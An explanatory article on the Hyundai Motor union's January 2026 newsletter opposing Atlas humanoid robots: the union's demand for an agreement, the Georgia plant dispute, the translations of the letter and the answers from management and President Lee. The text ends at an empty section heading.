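# The Hyundai Motor union's January 2026 letter on Atlas humanoid robots: its demands, the responses and the outcome

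## Hyundai, its union and the robot plan of January 2026

On 22 January 2026 the labour union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor warned its members in a newsletter that humanoid robots would bring "employment shocks", and said that none would enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management. Reuters reported the warning the same day in *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), describing the newsletter as an internal letter. The robot was Atlas, a humanoid made by the American company Boston Dynamics, which belongs to the same business group as Hyundai Motor. On 5 January the group had announced that Atlas would start work in 2028 at a car plant in the US state of Georgia, whereas the union's members work in Korea.

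### The companies

Hyundai Motor Company makes cars under the Hyundai and Genesis names. It is the largest shareholder in the Korean carmaker Kia, with 35.17% at the end of 2025 according to Kia, but Kia negotiates separately with its own workers. The two carmakers and their affiliates in parts, logistics and other trades form Hyundai Motor Group. The group sold 7.27 million vehicles in 2025, making it the world's third-largest carmaker, and its operating profit of 20.5 trillion won ($13.9 billion) was second to Toyota's, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor ranks 2nd in operating profit among global automotive peers* (2026).

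Hyundai Motor Group's main companies own shares in one another in a loop, with no single parent company at the top. According to *Hyundai Motor Secures 'Capital' Through Stock Listing* in The Asia Business Daily, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis is the largest shareholder of Hyundai Motor (21.43% in 2021), Hyundai Motor is the largest shareholder of Kia, and Kia owns part of Mobis. Euisun Chung chairs the group. Announcements about robots usually come from "the Group", but the union's employer is Hyundai Motor Company alone.

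The group agreed in December 2020 to buy 80% of Boston Dynamics from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $880 million. Woo reported in *Hyundai Motor Acquires 'Boston Dynamics' for 960 Billion KRW* that Chung, the group's chairman, put in about 240 billion won of his own money for a 20% stake. The group took control in June 2021. Five years later, according to Herald Business, Hyundai Motor, the company that bargains with the union, held 28% of the robot maker, Chung 22.6%, Kia 17.2%, Mobis 11.3%, the logistics affiliate Hyundai Glovis 11.25% and SoftBank 9.65%. Chung and the group's companies together held about 90%. In July 2026 Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirmed that its shareholders were seeking to buy SoftBank's remaining stake.

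### The union

The union is the Hyundai Motor chapter of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, an industry-wide body that sets guidelines for its chapters' wage demands. The parent union also takes part in negotiations in person; one of its vice-chairs attended the opening meeting of the 2025 talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Begins Wage Talks*.

Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, reports that the union had 39,638 members in August 2026. It was larger before then. Nearly 50,000 workers joined a strike in 2016, and 42,593 were eligible to vote in the union's December 2025 leadership election. The decline began well before any humanoid robot was due in a Hyundai plant.

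Hyundai's Korean car production centres on the southern city of Ulsan, with further plants at Asan and Jeonju. All three plants run two shifts a day. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor workers stage full-scale strike over wage disputes* (2026) describes the walkout that stopped them in the summer of 2026. Ulsan had the highest income per head in South Korea in 2013, and Reuters' *Hyundai's South Korea labour woes strike again* attributes this largely to the union's success in wage negotiations.

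The union saw strikes as part of that success. A union spokesman, Kwon Oh-il, told Reuters in 2013 that the company had accepted part of the union's demands "only after we staged strikes". Workers founded the union in 1987, and by 2013 it had gone on strike in all but four years. In the 2012 strike, the costliest up to then, Hyundai lost production of more than 82,000 cars worth 1.7 trillion won. Most of the strikes were partial, meaning that workers stopped for some hours of each shift. Full-day strikes are much rarer. The one in September 2016 was the first since 2004, according to Rappler.

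After 2018, Hyundai and the union settled their yearly talks without a strike until September 2025, when the union called partial strikes on three successive days. The union did stop work for two hours per shift in July 2023, but it was joining a general strike of the metal workers' union, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Strikes for the First Time in 5 Years* reported. In the 2025 talks, the union wanted 141,300 won more in monthly base pay and Hyundai first offered 87,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Decides on First Strike in 7 Years*. The union also wanted Hyundai to raise the retirement age from 60 to as high as 64.

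Three months later, in December 2025, the members elected Lee Jong-cheol as their new leader. He won 17,879 votes, or 54.6% of the ballots cast, against 14,228 for Lim Bugyu. About 42% of all eligible members voted for him. Lee had joined Hyundai in 1996 and had once led the union's division at Ulsan's Plant 4. The Korean press described him as a hardliner, partly because he had received a suspended prison sentence in 2008 over protests against changes to labour law.

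The Asia Business Daily's *4.5-Day Workweek and Progressive Severance Pay* lists Lee's campaign pledges, including a 35-hour week instead of the current 40, severance pay that rises with length of service, a bigger regular bonus and more hiring. It lists no pledges about robots. Lee won the election a few weeks before the group announced its plan for Atlas, and had led the union for only a short time when it published its letter.

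### How bargaining works

Hyundai and the union negotiate pay every year. Their collective agreement, which covers working conditions, can last up to three years under Korean law, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the trade union act (as amended to January 2021). In 2025 the two sides negotiated pay and the collective agreement together.

A collective agreement overrides the company's work rules and individual employment contracts, voiding any part of them that conflicts with its standards on working conditions. If the agreement expires while the parties are still negotiating a new one, it stays in force for three more months. If it contains a clause extending it until a new agreement is signed, it stays in force until then, though either side can end it with six months' notice. A sentence about robots in the agreement could therefore be very useful to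 the union. Whether Hyundai's existing agreement already gave the union a legal right to refuse new technology became a separate dispute after the letter.

The yearly talks usually open in May or June. The law requires both sides to bargain in good faith but not to make concessions. If the union decides that the talks have failed, it declares a breakdown and applies for mediation to the Central Labor Relations Commission, a state body. A three-member panel representing employers, workers and the public interest then has ten days to help the two sides reach an agreement, which can be extended by another ten. The panel may propose a settlement, which either side can reject. If both accept it, it has the same force as a collective agreement.

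The union must also hold a direct, secret ballot of its members. A strike needs the support of a majority of all members, so abstentions count against it. According to Yoo's *Hyundai Motor Union Secures Right to Strike*, the usual rule is that the union may lawfully strike once its members have voted in favour and the commission has ended its mediation. The ballot and mediation can overlap. Mediation can delay a strike for a few weeks but can't prohibit it.

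Talks for the 2026 round opened on 6 May, and the union declared them broken down at the eleventh session in June, Financial News (2026) reported. The union then asked for mediation and held its ballot before the commission had ruled. Of 39,668 eligible members, 34,371 (86.65%) voted for action. This did not mean a strike was imminent, because the two sides had often reached a tentative deal after the union secured the right to strike, as the Asia Business Daily pointed out in *Hyundai Motor Union Approves Strike Vote*. To that extent, the ballot is a bargaining tool and a "yes" is close to routine. Members then hold a final vote on any tentative deal.

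By law, Hyundai doesn't have to pay strikers for the hours they miss, and it may not bring in outside workers to replace them. This probably helps explain why the union prefers partial strikes, which stop the assembly line but cost each member only a few hours' wages.

### The plan announced at CES

The group presented its robot strategy on 5 January 2026 at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), a yearly technology trade fair in Las Vegas. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) used the term "physical AI" for systems that collect real-world data through hardware and make their own decisions, such as robots, smart factories and self-driving cars. It expected humanoids to become the largest part of the physical AI market.

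The group planned to use Atlas first at Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, its new plant near Savannah, Georgia, which builds electric and hybrid cars. From 2028 the robots would do parts sequencing there, which means putting parts in the order needed for the different models and versions that follow one another down the assembly line. By 2030 they would move on to assembling components, and later to work with heavy loads, repetitive motions and "other complex operations". The group promised to check safety and quality one process at a time, and said that human workers would train and supervise the robots.

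The announcement of 5 January was vaguer about where Atlas would go after Georgia. The plan was to scale up "across entire production sites" as the robot proved itself, but the announcement gave no date and did not mention a Korean plant. Four days later, in a release about an award for Atlas, Boston Dynamics (2026) gave the aim as "further global expansion by 2030". For a worker in Ulsan, this meant that robots could arrive within four years rather than at some unspecified date.

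The group also wanted to be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028 in a new American factory, part of a $26 billion investment programme in the United States. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* placed this factory at the Metaplant and took all 30,000 to be Atlas machines, but the group's own text mentioned only "robot units" and a site in the United States. Many of the robots were for the group itself. In its release of 5 January, Boston Dynamics (2026) wrote that Hyundai was preparing to put "tens of thousands" of Boston Dynamics robots into Hyundai's own factories, and a figure of 25,000 followed in May 2026. Korea's part in the strategy was mainly to receive investment. The group planned to invest 125.2 trillion won there over five years, with AI-driven robotics as a main focus.

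### What Atlas could do in January 2026

Car plants have used fixed robot arms for decades, and Hyundai Motor Group already had Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, at work in Savannah. But a fixed arm does one job in one place, and engineers have to arrange the line around it. A humanoid is meant to work at a station designed for a person and to switch tasks when needed, so it could affect assembly jobs that earlier automation had left to people.

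On paper, Atlas was well suited to such work. The Boston Dynamics (2026) sales sheet lists a height of 1.9 metres, a weight of 90 kilograms, cameras that see in all directions, touch sensors in the hands and 56 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its joints to move). The robot could lift up to 50 kilograms and reach 2.3 metres. It could operate autonomously, or a person could steer it remotely or from a tablet. Boston Dynamics also claimed that Atlas could learn most tasks in under a day, and that once one robot had learned a task, the company could copy the skill to all the others.

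The battery figures matter most for a plant that runs in shifts. One charge lasted four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and Atlas could then change its own battery in three minutes. Recharging took an hour and a half, less than the shorter running time, so in principle one spare battery could keep a robot working around the clock, with little more than half an hour a day lost to battery changes.

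These were the manufacturer's specifications, and there was much less evidence from factory work. The robot that performed live on stage in Las Vegas was a prototype. Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version at the same event and was only then starting to build it. Every unit due in 2026 would go either to a new Hyundai training centre in the United States or to Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that was to help develop the robot's software, so none would go to a production line. However, the Asia Business Daily's *Building an Ecosystem Through Affiliate Collaboration* mentions a recent trial at the Metaplant car factory in which Atlas lifted objects and "car bodies" (presumably parts of them, since a complete body weighs far more than 50 kilograms). Neither company's announcement of 5 January included figures for how quickly or accurately Atlas handled parts, which a plant manager would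 need to compare it with a person.

Other humanoids had somewhat more of a track record than Atlas. The most detailed comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot, made by the start-up Figure AI, reportedly handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation, or 72 an hour (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, 2026). This shows that a humanoid could do a narrow, repetitive job in a working car plant for months. It is much weaker evidence that one could do general assembly, which Hyundai itself did not expect Atlas to begin before the end of the decade.

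### The Metaplant and the share price

In 2025 Hyundai Motor said it would raise the capacity of its Georgia plant, the Metaplant, to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, as it adjusted to US tariffs on imported cars. That equals about 7% of the vehicles the group sold worldwide in 2025. The expansion was unrelated to robots, but Atlas was due to arrive at the same plant in the same year, and the union objected to both the expansion and the robots in its letter.

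Hyundai Motor's shares rose about 65%, from 308,500 won on 6 January to 510,000 won on 23 January. Korea JoongAng Daily dated the surge from the unveiling of Atlas at CES, and Reuters also linked the record share price to the robot plan. The rise surely had other causes as well, but its timing suggests that Atlas contributed. The union published its letter on 22 January, the day before the shares reached 510,000 won, so the letter did not immediately end the rally.

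## What the letter of 22 January said and demanded

Reuters' phrase "internal letter" makes the text sound more confidential than it was. The union wrote it for its own members, but Korean outlets reported on it the same day as Reuters. Kim (2026) published *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동* ("Hyundai Motor union puts the brakes on Atlas") in ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, at 16:33 Seoul time on Thursday 22 January. Kim called the text a union newsletter and treated it as a public declaration of opposition. The Korea Times (2026) also carried the story that day.

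The Korea Times and The Asia Business Daily (2026) called the letter a statement. Cygnus (2026), in *Hyundai Union Flags 'Employment Shock' Over Atlas Humanoid Robot Rollout*, called it an internal bulletin, and the trade site Just Auto called it "a note seen by Reuters".

Reports also differ on the date. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported in English that the union had spoken on its website on Friday 23 January. The Indian agency IANS repeated this version in *Hyundai Motor union objects to deployment of humanoid robots* (2026), and NewKerala published a longer copy as *Hyundai Union Vows to Block Humanoid Robots on Assembly Lines* (2026). The arguments in Yonhap's version match those in Thursday's reports, including the figures for the Georgia plant. Yonhap was therefore probably describing the same text a day late, although the union may have posted a second version online.

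### "Employment shocks" and the profit motive

Kim quotes the union in Korean at some length, so readers can check the English versions. The union predicted that putting robots into production would cause an employment shock. It then told management to bear in mind that not a single robot could enter the workplace without a labour-management agreement. The union addressed this order to the company in a newsletter for workers, so it clearly expected management to read it.

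In the passages that the press quoted, the union didn't say how many jobs were at risk, which ones, or by when. It also didn't say whether the predicted shock would consist of dismissals or reduced hiring, and the reports differ on this. The German technology site heise, in *Union mobilizes against the use of humanoid robots at Hyundai*, described a fear of layoffs and of jobs disappearing for good with nothing to replace them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the union said that robots would give the company a justification for not hiring people. The distinction matters because Hyundai could keep a promise of no layoffs and still shrink its workforce for years by not replacing people who retire.

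In *AI robots to bring 'employment shocks,' Hyundai Motor's South Korea union warns*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Yoo (2026) took the union to mean that large-scale installations would cause the shock. This is plausible, since a few robots sorting parts could hardly have such an effect. But the union's condition applied from the first robot. One likely reason is that a union can bargain harder before any robots arrive than after hundreds are at work. Yoo also called the warning the first clear sign that a major South Korean union would resist the spread of AI.

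The union next accused Hyundai, in Reuters' summary, of wanting to raise profits by using robots to reduce its workforce. The original wording was more ideological. The union compared the yearly pay of the three workers needed to staff one job around the clock with the cost of a robot, which needs only maintenance after purchase. It concluded that robots offered a good pretext to "capitalists" who sought maximum profit. The Korea Times and The Asia Business Daily kept the word "capitalists", but Korea JoongAng Daily replaced it with "a profit-seeking company".

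The union's argument rested on Hyundai's incentives. If robots are cheaper than workers, the company has a reason to replace people, but that doesn't show that it planned to. In the quoted passages, the union cited no company document or remark showing that Hyundai had decided to cut jobs, and in Yonhap's version it said only that the company was "apparently" bringing in robots to reduce labour costs.

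According to Kim, the union also wrote that Hyundai's main business was still making and selling cars, but that investors now valued the company as a maker of robots and AI. The union saw this as the main reason Hyundai had become the third most valuable company on the Korean stock market. The Asia Business Daily quotes its reaction: "We don't know whether to laugh or cry."

BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce* presents the union's remarks as criticism of the investors' excitement. That seems too simple, because members who own Hyundai shares could profit from news of robots that might one day do their jobs, and some probably gained from the rally. Hyundai's pay offers can include company shares, and its summer 2026 offer included 15 per worker, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

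### The complaint about Georgia

The union treated its second complaint, about the Metaplant in Georgia, as seriously as the one about robots, although most English-language reports led with the robots and put the Metaplant near the end. In one sentence that Kim quotes, the union called both the transfer of production overseas and the introduction of robots "one-way traffic" (*ilbang tonghaeng*), meaning that management was acting without the union's agreement, and said it would never tolerate this. Korea JoongAng Daily translated the same idea as a "unilateral push".

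The union claimed that the transfer of production to Georgia had already left two of Hyundai's Korean plants with too few cars to build, threatening job security there. Yang and Jin, Kim, and Yonhap all report the claim, but none names the plants or the models. Both plants could be in the same city, since the Ulsan complex alone contains several numbered plants. Korean lines making electric and hybrid cars were presumably the most exposed, since the Metaplant makes them too.

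A shortage of cars to build can reduce workers' pay well before anyone loses a job. Part of their pay depends on the hours they work, as Huxiu explains when discussing the summer wage talks, so less production means less overtime.

The Korea Times quotes the union as saying that the Metaplant's annual capacity was below 100,000 vehicles and would exceed 500,000 by 2028, which the union took as proof of an "obvious intention" to move Korean production abroad. Yonhap, however, gives the figure of under 100,000 as the plant's current output, and Cygnus puts its existing capacity at 300,000. If Cygnus is right, the union compared the plant's current output with its planned capacity, and so presented a two-thirds increase in capacity as a fivefold one.

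The complaint doesn't depend on that figure, though. Ulsan loses production if the Metaplant builds cars for American buyers that Ulsan would otherwise have exported, but not if those cars go to new customers. A larger plant in Georgia could have either effect. US tariffs on imported cars make a loss more likely, because they raise the cost of supplying American buyers from Korea.

Later events partly supported the union's claims. In October 2026, eDaily, a Korean business newspaper, reported that Hyundai wanted to move production of about 74,000 Palisade hybrid SUVs a year from Ulsan to the United States, with a target date of the second quarter of 2027. The company was discussing replacement work and job security with the union. The plan is clearly the kind of transfer the union had warned about, but it doesn't show that earlier transfers had caused shortages at two plants by January.

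The harshest sentence in Kim's account concerns Georgia rather than Atlas. After describing the two plants, the union wrote that if management wanted to wreck labour relations, the union would "show it the end" of that road. The quoted passages do not mention a strike, but given this union, management would almost certainly have understood the sentence as a threat of one.

The two complaints are also connected economically. A robot in Georgia doesn't replace a worker in Ulsan, but if it makes the Georgia plant cheaper to run, Hyundai has more reason to build cars there. The union could therefore lose work to robots even if it kept them all out of Korea. The union doesn't say this in the quoted sentences, but this link would explain why it made both complaints under a single heading.

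### How the key sentence changed in translation

The sentence about "not a single robot" became the best-known part of the letter, and it reached readers in several forms.

| Report | Name for the text | What the union would keep out | Condition for entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim (in Korean) | Newsletter | Any robot | Labour–management agreement |
| Yang and Jin | Internal letter | Any "robot using new technology" | Labour–management agreement |
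| The Korea Times | Statement | Any robot | Agreement between union and management |
| The Asia Business Daily | Statement | Any robot | Labour–management agreement |
| NewKerala (from Yonhap) | Remarks on the union's website | Any "humanoid robot" | Agreement in the quotation, "prior consultation" in the summary |
| Korea JoongAng Daily | Newsletter | Any "Atlas robot" | None in this sentence |

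Kim's quotation of the sentence lacks the words "using new technology". The union used "new technology" elsewhere in the letter, followed by "robot automation" in brackets, so either Kim shortened the sentence or Reuters combined two passages. Yonhap's "humanoid" and Korea JoongAng Daily's "Atlas" look like attempts to clarify the meaning, since everyone knew which robot had prompted the letter, but they also narrow the demand.

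Weber (2026), in *Hyundai Union Decries Humanoid Use in Factories*, an article for the American trade magazine Assembly, credits Reuters with the statement that workers would "under no circumstances" welcome the plan. That wording comes from The Korea Times' translation and isn't in the Reuters report.

The most important difference is between agreement and consultation. Yonhap's English report opens by saying the union would oppose any deployment "without prior consultation", but then quotes it demanding an agreement. Hyundai could consult the union and still install the robots over its objections, whereas a requirement for agreement would let the union block them. The Korean words *hapui* (agreement) and *hyeobui* (consultation) are easy to confuse because they differ by a single vowel in Korean script. Kim's quotations use *hapui* throughout. The eDaily report on the Palisade uses *hyeobui*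 for the talks about moving the car, which suggests that Hyundai was discussing the move with the union but did not necessarily need its consent.

### A ban or a condition?

In the key sentence of the Korean original, the union said that no Atlas robot could come onto the factory floor without agreement between labor and management. Kim, Yang and Jin, The Korea Times, The Asia Business Daily and Yonhap all include that condition in the sentence. Korea JoongAng Daily left it out, which turns the sentence into an outright ban, but the same article also quotes the union as rejecting a unilateral push "without labor-management consensus". The union would have had little reason to add those words if it also meant to reject a plan on which the two sides had agreed.

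Huxiu came to the same conclusion in July, reporting that the union wanted a formal right to negotiate before robots arrived, not a permanent ban. It adds that the union wanted guarantees on jobs, wages and transfers to other work settled in advance. Those guarantees don't appear in the January quotations, so they probably reflect what the union was asking for by the summer. A right to negotiate is also weaker than the agreement the union insisted on in January.

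The union said in the letter that workers would not welcome Atlas, but it did not say that it would refuse the robots whatever Hyundai offered. The Asia Business Daily quoted it as saying that "no matter the circumstances", the deployment of Atlas was unwelcome from the workers' point of view. The Korea Times translated the same passage with "under no circumstances". The wording sounds like a flat refusal, but unions do sign agreements that their members dislike if they get enough in return.

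The letter set a very strict condition. The union claimed a veto but named no terms on which it would consent. It was unclear from the letter whether the union wanted a retraining programme, a guarantee of every existing job, or something that Hyundai could never provide. As long as the union withheld both its terms and its consent, the condition would work much like a ban.

The union may well have been vague on purpose. If it had named terms in January, months before the yearly talks, it would have limited what it could ask for later. A newsletter also committed it to less than a formal bargaining proposal would have.

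At least in the passages quoted, the union did not ask Hyundai to sell Boston Dynamics, abandon the American robot factory or withdraw the plan announced at CES. It also did not ask for retraining, a guaranteed number of jobs or a share of the money that robots might save. It insisted that Hyundai needed its agreement to move production to Georgia, but it didn't say how many cars the two Korean plants should get back.

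### What the union left undefined

Taken literally, the Korean sentence covers every robot, even a new welding arm of a type that Hyundai has used for decades, which the union can hardly have meant. Reuters' wording, "using new technology", sets a more sensible limit, but leaves unclear whether the rule would apply to an ordinary robot arm with new AI software. Boston Dynamics' other robots are a harder case. Kim reports that the planned output of 30,000 robots a year includes Spot and Stretch as well as Atlas. If the union was worried about lost jobs, a wheeled robot that moved parts would raise the same problem as one on legs.

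The union also didn't say where its rule applied. The Korea Times wrote that it opposed humanoid robots on Hyundai's assembly lines "here and abroad", and heise likewise described a fear about plants in both places. This reading has some support, since Georgia was the only site Hyundai had named for Atlas and the union put no geographical limit on the word "workplace". But the union's members work in Korea, and Yonhap reports that its concern was job security at the domestic plants. The Korean word Kim quotes, *hyeonjang*, means the site where work is done, and members in Ulsan would most naturally take it to mean their own. The rule therefore seems more likely to cover only the Korean plants, though the quoted text doesn't rule out the wider reading.

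The narrower demand had practical significance. In July 2025, Korea JoongAng Daily had reported, citing an unnamed person in the car industry, that the first trial in Georgia would help decide whether Atlas also went to Hyundai's electric vehicle plant in Ulsan and to a Kia plant in Gwangmyeong, near Seoul. The union's demand would cover the Ulsan plant but not the Kia plant, where bargaining is separate.

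The trial of Atlas at the Metaplant was under way by late November 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Begins Deploying Humanoids at Hyundai Motor Plant*. If the union's rule had covered trials at foreign plants, Hyundai would already have broken it two months before the letter. But the union wrote about robots entering the workplace as something still to come, which is another reason to think it meant Korean plants.

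"Not a single robot" would seem to cover even one test robot in Korea that replaced nobody. Management could reply that a test is not yet a deployment. The union would have good reason to resist that argument, because Hyundai planned to use tests to decide where to use Atlas next, and an agreement reached after a successful test would come late in the process.

Finally, the union did not say whether the agreement would be a single contract covering all robots or a separate decision for each production line and each new task. Hyundai planned to expand Atlas's tasks in stages, so with separate decisions the union could bargain again over each new task, while under a single contract it would give up its veto once, for whatever it could get at the time.

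## How management and the president answered, January to March 2026

Hyundai gave Reuters no immediate comment on the day of the letter, and it appears not to have replied publicly and directly to the union before its shareholders' meeting on 26 March. Its executives talked about Atlas during those two months, but mostly to investors. On 29 January, President Lee Jae-myung compared the arrival of robots to a massive cart that nobody could avoid, and suggested that the union was only bargaining.

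### What Hyundai told its investors

Hyundai held a conference call on its 2025 results on 29 January, within hours of the president's remarks. According to Hyundai Motor's *Q4 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), analysts from three securities firms asked questions, and none raised the union's demand. One, Jinsuk Kim of Mirae, suggested that humanoids might be in the Metaplant by September or October. An executive replied that Hyundai planned a proof of concept there at the end of 2026, a trial to show that the robots can do the work. Atlas had already been on trial at the plant in November 2025, so the new trial would presumably be larger or more formal.

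Hyundai Motor's chief executive, José Muñoz, came closer to addressing jobs in March. In *CEO Letter to Shareholders*, Muñoz (2026) wrote that the group's strategy emphasised robots "designed to augment how our people work, not replace them". He did not mention the union or say how many jobs Hyundai expected to lose or create. He also reported that analysts no longer saw Hyundai only as a carmaker and that its market value had risen by more than 120% since CES. The union had made much the same observation in January, with mixed feelings.

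At the meeting, shareholders reappointed Muñoz to the board and heard about Hyundai's plans for software and self-driving cars. BizHankook's *Hyundai Motor Adds 'Vehicle Rental Business' at Shareholder Meeting* mentions no discussion of Atlas or the union. Shareholders also allowed Hyundai to pay employees with up to 1.1 million of its own shares over the following year, though these shares give workers no real say over where the robots go.

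Muñoz returned to the subject on 14 April, at a conference run by the news company Semafor. He said that robots were meant to make workers' lives easier, then that the aim was to raise productivity, cut costs and improve quality. According to The Korea Times (2026), he said that Hyundai does not see robots "as a means of workforce reduction". According to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai's Munoz* (2026), he said that Hyundai does not see them "simply as a tool" for that purpose. Only the second wording leaves room for job cuts as one purpose among several.

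### What this answered, and what it left open

Muñoz was repeating a position that Hyundai Motor Group had set out on 5 January, before the letter. The group had promised "human-centered automation", in which robots would take on dangerous, repetitive or physically heavy work while people kept full control. This was the company's best argument, because lifting heavy parts all day injures people, and few workers would choose to do it if they could keep their pay without it. The group had also promised to check each process first, so it was not proposing to fill a plant with untested machines.

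The argument partly rebuts the union's charge about motive, since a company can have reasons other than payroll for buying a robot, but it does much less to rule out the "employment shock". Much assembly work is repetitive, so a promise to give repetitive work to robots could affect the jobs of many union members. Muñoz also did not promise in his letter that Hyundai would fill the jobs of people who retire.

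Hyundai wanted people to train and oversee the robots instead, but production workers in Ulsan had little reason to count on these jobs. The company didn't say how many people it would need, or where, and both the first training centre and the robot factory were to be in the United States. The group also planned to sell maintenance and remote monitoring to robot customers, so some of the repair jobs might go to another group company rather than to Hyundai Motor employees in Ulsan.

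The union's comparison of wages with the cost of a robot also went unanswered. Muñoz confirmed in April that lower costs were among Hyundai's aims, and in January the group had promised outside customers "immediate ROI" (return on investment) from robots on subscription. Saved wages are the obvious source of that return, though some of it could come from fewer injuries or defects.

Muñoz partly confirmed the union's fears about Georgia. His first priority for 2026 was to build more cars close to customers, and Hyundai was spending $12 billion to raise its American capacity to 1.2 million vehicles a year. He could cite the group's 125 trillion won investment in Korea as evidence that it wasn't abandoning the country. That was over 40% more than in the previous five years, and 36.2 trillion won of it was for production infrastructure. However, investing in a plant doesn't guarantee how many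 cars it will build, and he said nothing about the two Korean plants the union described as short of work.

Hyundai neither accepted nor rejected the letter's main demand, for an agreement, in these statements. In July a Hyundai official said that the two sides had agreed to study and discuss the matter together but had decided nothing (Yoo, 2026, *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*).

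Describing robots as assistants may also help an employer avoid consulting workers about them. Song Gwan-cheol, a researcher at the Korea Labor and Society Institute, has studied AI in Korean call centres. He told Lee Hyo-sang (2026), in *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?*, that companies regard AI as a tool that makes work more convenient and see no need to consult anyone about it, while unions regard it as a change in working conditions. Only 1.5% of the agents in his survey said management and workers had held talks before AI was introduced.

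The survey also suggests what "assistance" can mean in practice. Once AI handled the first stage of enquiries, call-centre agents each handled 13.9% fewer on average, but the average call grew from 6.95 to 7.55 minutes because agents were left with the harder cases. Car plants are different, and a robot that takes over heavy lifting could well make the remaining work easier. Still, the result is a reason to ask Hyundai which tasks would be left for people, since the company had not said.

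### The president and the "massive cart"

On the afternoon of 29 January, President Lee told a meeting of his senior aides that a union had apparently declared that it would keep robots out of the workplace. He didn't name the union, but there was little doubt that he meant Hyundai Motor's. He didn't take the declaration at face value. Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026) quotes him as calling the opposition "part of their bargaining strategy" rather than genuine. In The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era*, he says more cautiously that it "may be part of its overall protest strategy".

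He compared AI robots to steam engines, which spread even though workers who feared for their jobs had called for them to be destroyed. He said the robots would work around the clock in "dark factories", which need no lighting because no people work in them, so people had to learn new skills and adapt quickly.

The case for this view is strong when applied to Hyundai's competitors. Muñoz had told shareholders that competition was intensifying, particularly from Chinese carmakers, and a union in Ulsan can't stop those companies from using robots. If robots help them build cars more cheaply, Hyundai could lose sales and the union's members could lose their jobs, even if no humanoids enter their plant.

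The spread of steam engines gives the president's argument only limited support. It shows that workers couldn't keep the machines out for good, but the union had asked for an agreement before robots came in, which is a demand about terms. His two criticisms, that the union was bargaining and that it resembled the machine-breakers, also conflict. If the union was bargaining, it expected to accept robots on some terms, so the comparison was unfair. The wording of the letter fits bargaining much better than an attempt to stop the robots.

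Lee Sang-heon, who directs employment policy at the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), took a similar view. He called the union's stance a "typical bargaining tactic" and thought that finding ways to coexist with robots would be more practical, according to HRD's *ILO director urges workers to coexist with robots amid Hyundai protests*. But he has also defended the Luddites, who broke machines in early nineteenth-century Britain. He argues, in a book that Lee Hyo-sang quotes, that their real complaint was the lack of support for people whom the new machines made poor.

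### What he meant by a "basic society"

The president predicted that the owners of the means of production would become enormously rich while most people would struggle to find work, and said that this was happening faster than expected. His forecast was gloomier than anything the press quoted from the union's letter of 22 January. Hyundai described people and robots working side by side, so his view of the likely effect on jobs was closer to the union's than to the company's.

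In response, Lee proposed a serious discussion of a "basic society". In his politics, this means a society in which the state guarantees everyone a decent standard of living, through income support and services such as housing and health care, instead of only rescuing the poorest. The idea grew out of his earlier campaigning for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It is relevant to robots because most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages. If machines do most of the work, people will need another way to get a share.

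He said on 29 January that he had argued for this as mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul, because he expected ownership of productive technology to become polarised. He recalled that critics had called him a socialist or a communist, but said more people now seemed to agree. He also wanted as many people as possible to be able to take part in production, so he wasn't proposing simply to pay people to stay at home.

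In the reported remarks he named no programme, payment or tax, and said the country should start preparing "even if only gradually". The idea was already part of written government policy. The AI action plan, which the presidential AI strategy committee and the science ministry published in February 2026, lists an "AI basic society" as one of twelve strategic areas, alongside AI in industry and defence. The government had set out those areas in September 2025, months before the letter, so they were not a concession to the union.

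Even a generous basic society would meet only some of the union's concerns. It might keep workers who lost their jobs at Hyundai out of poverty, but they would almost certainly be worse off, because the union's members were among the best-paid industrial workers in Korea. It would also give members no influence over whether Hyundai brought in robots, or how fast.

### How the unions replied

The Hyundai union's parent body, the Korean Metal Workers' Union, answered the president the same day. It asked whether the state's role was only to let the cart roll, Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds* reported. In its view, a president should look after stability, the benefit of the majority and fair distribution. This was a good reply because it started from his own forecast. If he expected most people to struggle for work, that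 gave him more reason to help negotiate the change and workers more reason to seek protection before it began.

The parent union also rejected the label "21st-century Luddite movement". It said the Hyundai chapter had objected to management bypassing it, and had asked for discussions under the collective agreement because it expected effects on safety, working methods and job security. This wording is noticeably milder than "not a single robot", perhaps because a request for discussions is easier to defend in public than a veto. But the parent union didn't withdraw the chapter's demand for an agreement.

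The Hyundai union had put out a second newsletter that day, before the president spoke, according to The Korea Times. In it the union claimed that the group's leaders had discussed a project called "DF247" as a key priority at their annual forum in January. The union described the project as a "dream factory" that would run 24 hours a day using only AI robots, and wrote that there was "no place for humans anywhere in the plan". If this is accurate, it contradicts Hyundai's message that robots would assist people. However, The Korea Times gives only the union's account, and the project may never be built.

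The second newsletter explicitly linked robots to the transfer of production, a link missing from the quoted parts of the first. The union now predicted that Hyundai would move production to overseas plants where it could use robots, let some Korean factories fall idle, and eventually replace them with highly automated ones. If Hyundai does prefer to build cars where it is free to use robots, the union's position has a weakness, because a veto in Ulsan gives the company another reason to build them in Georgia. The union would need a say over moving production too, which may be why it had demanded both from the start.

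### What the government offered

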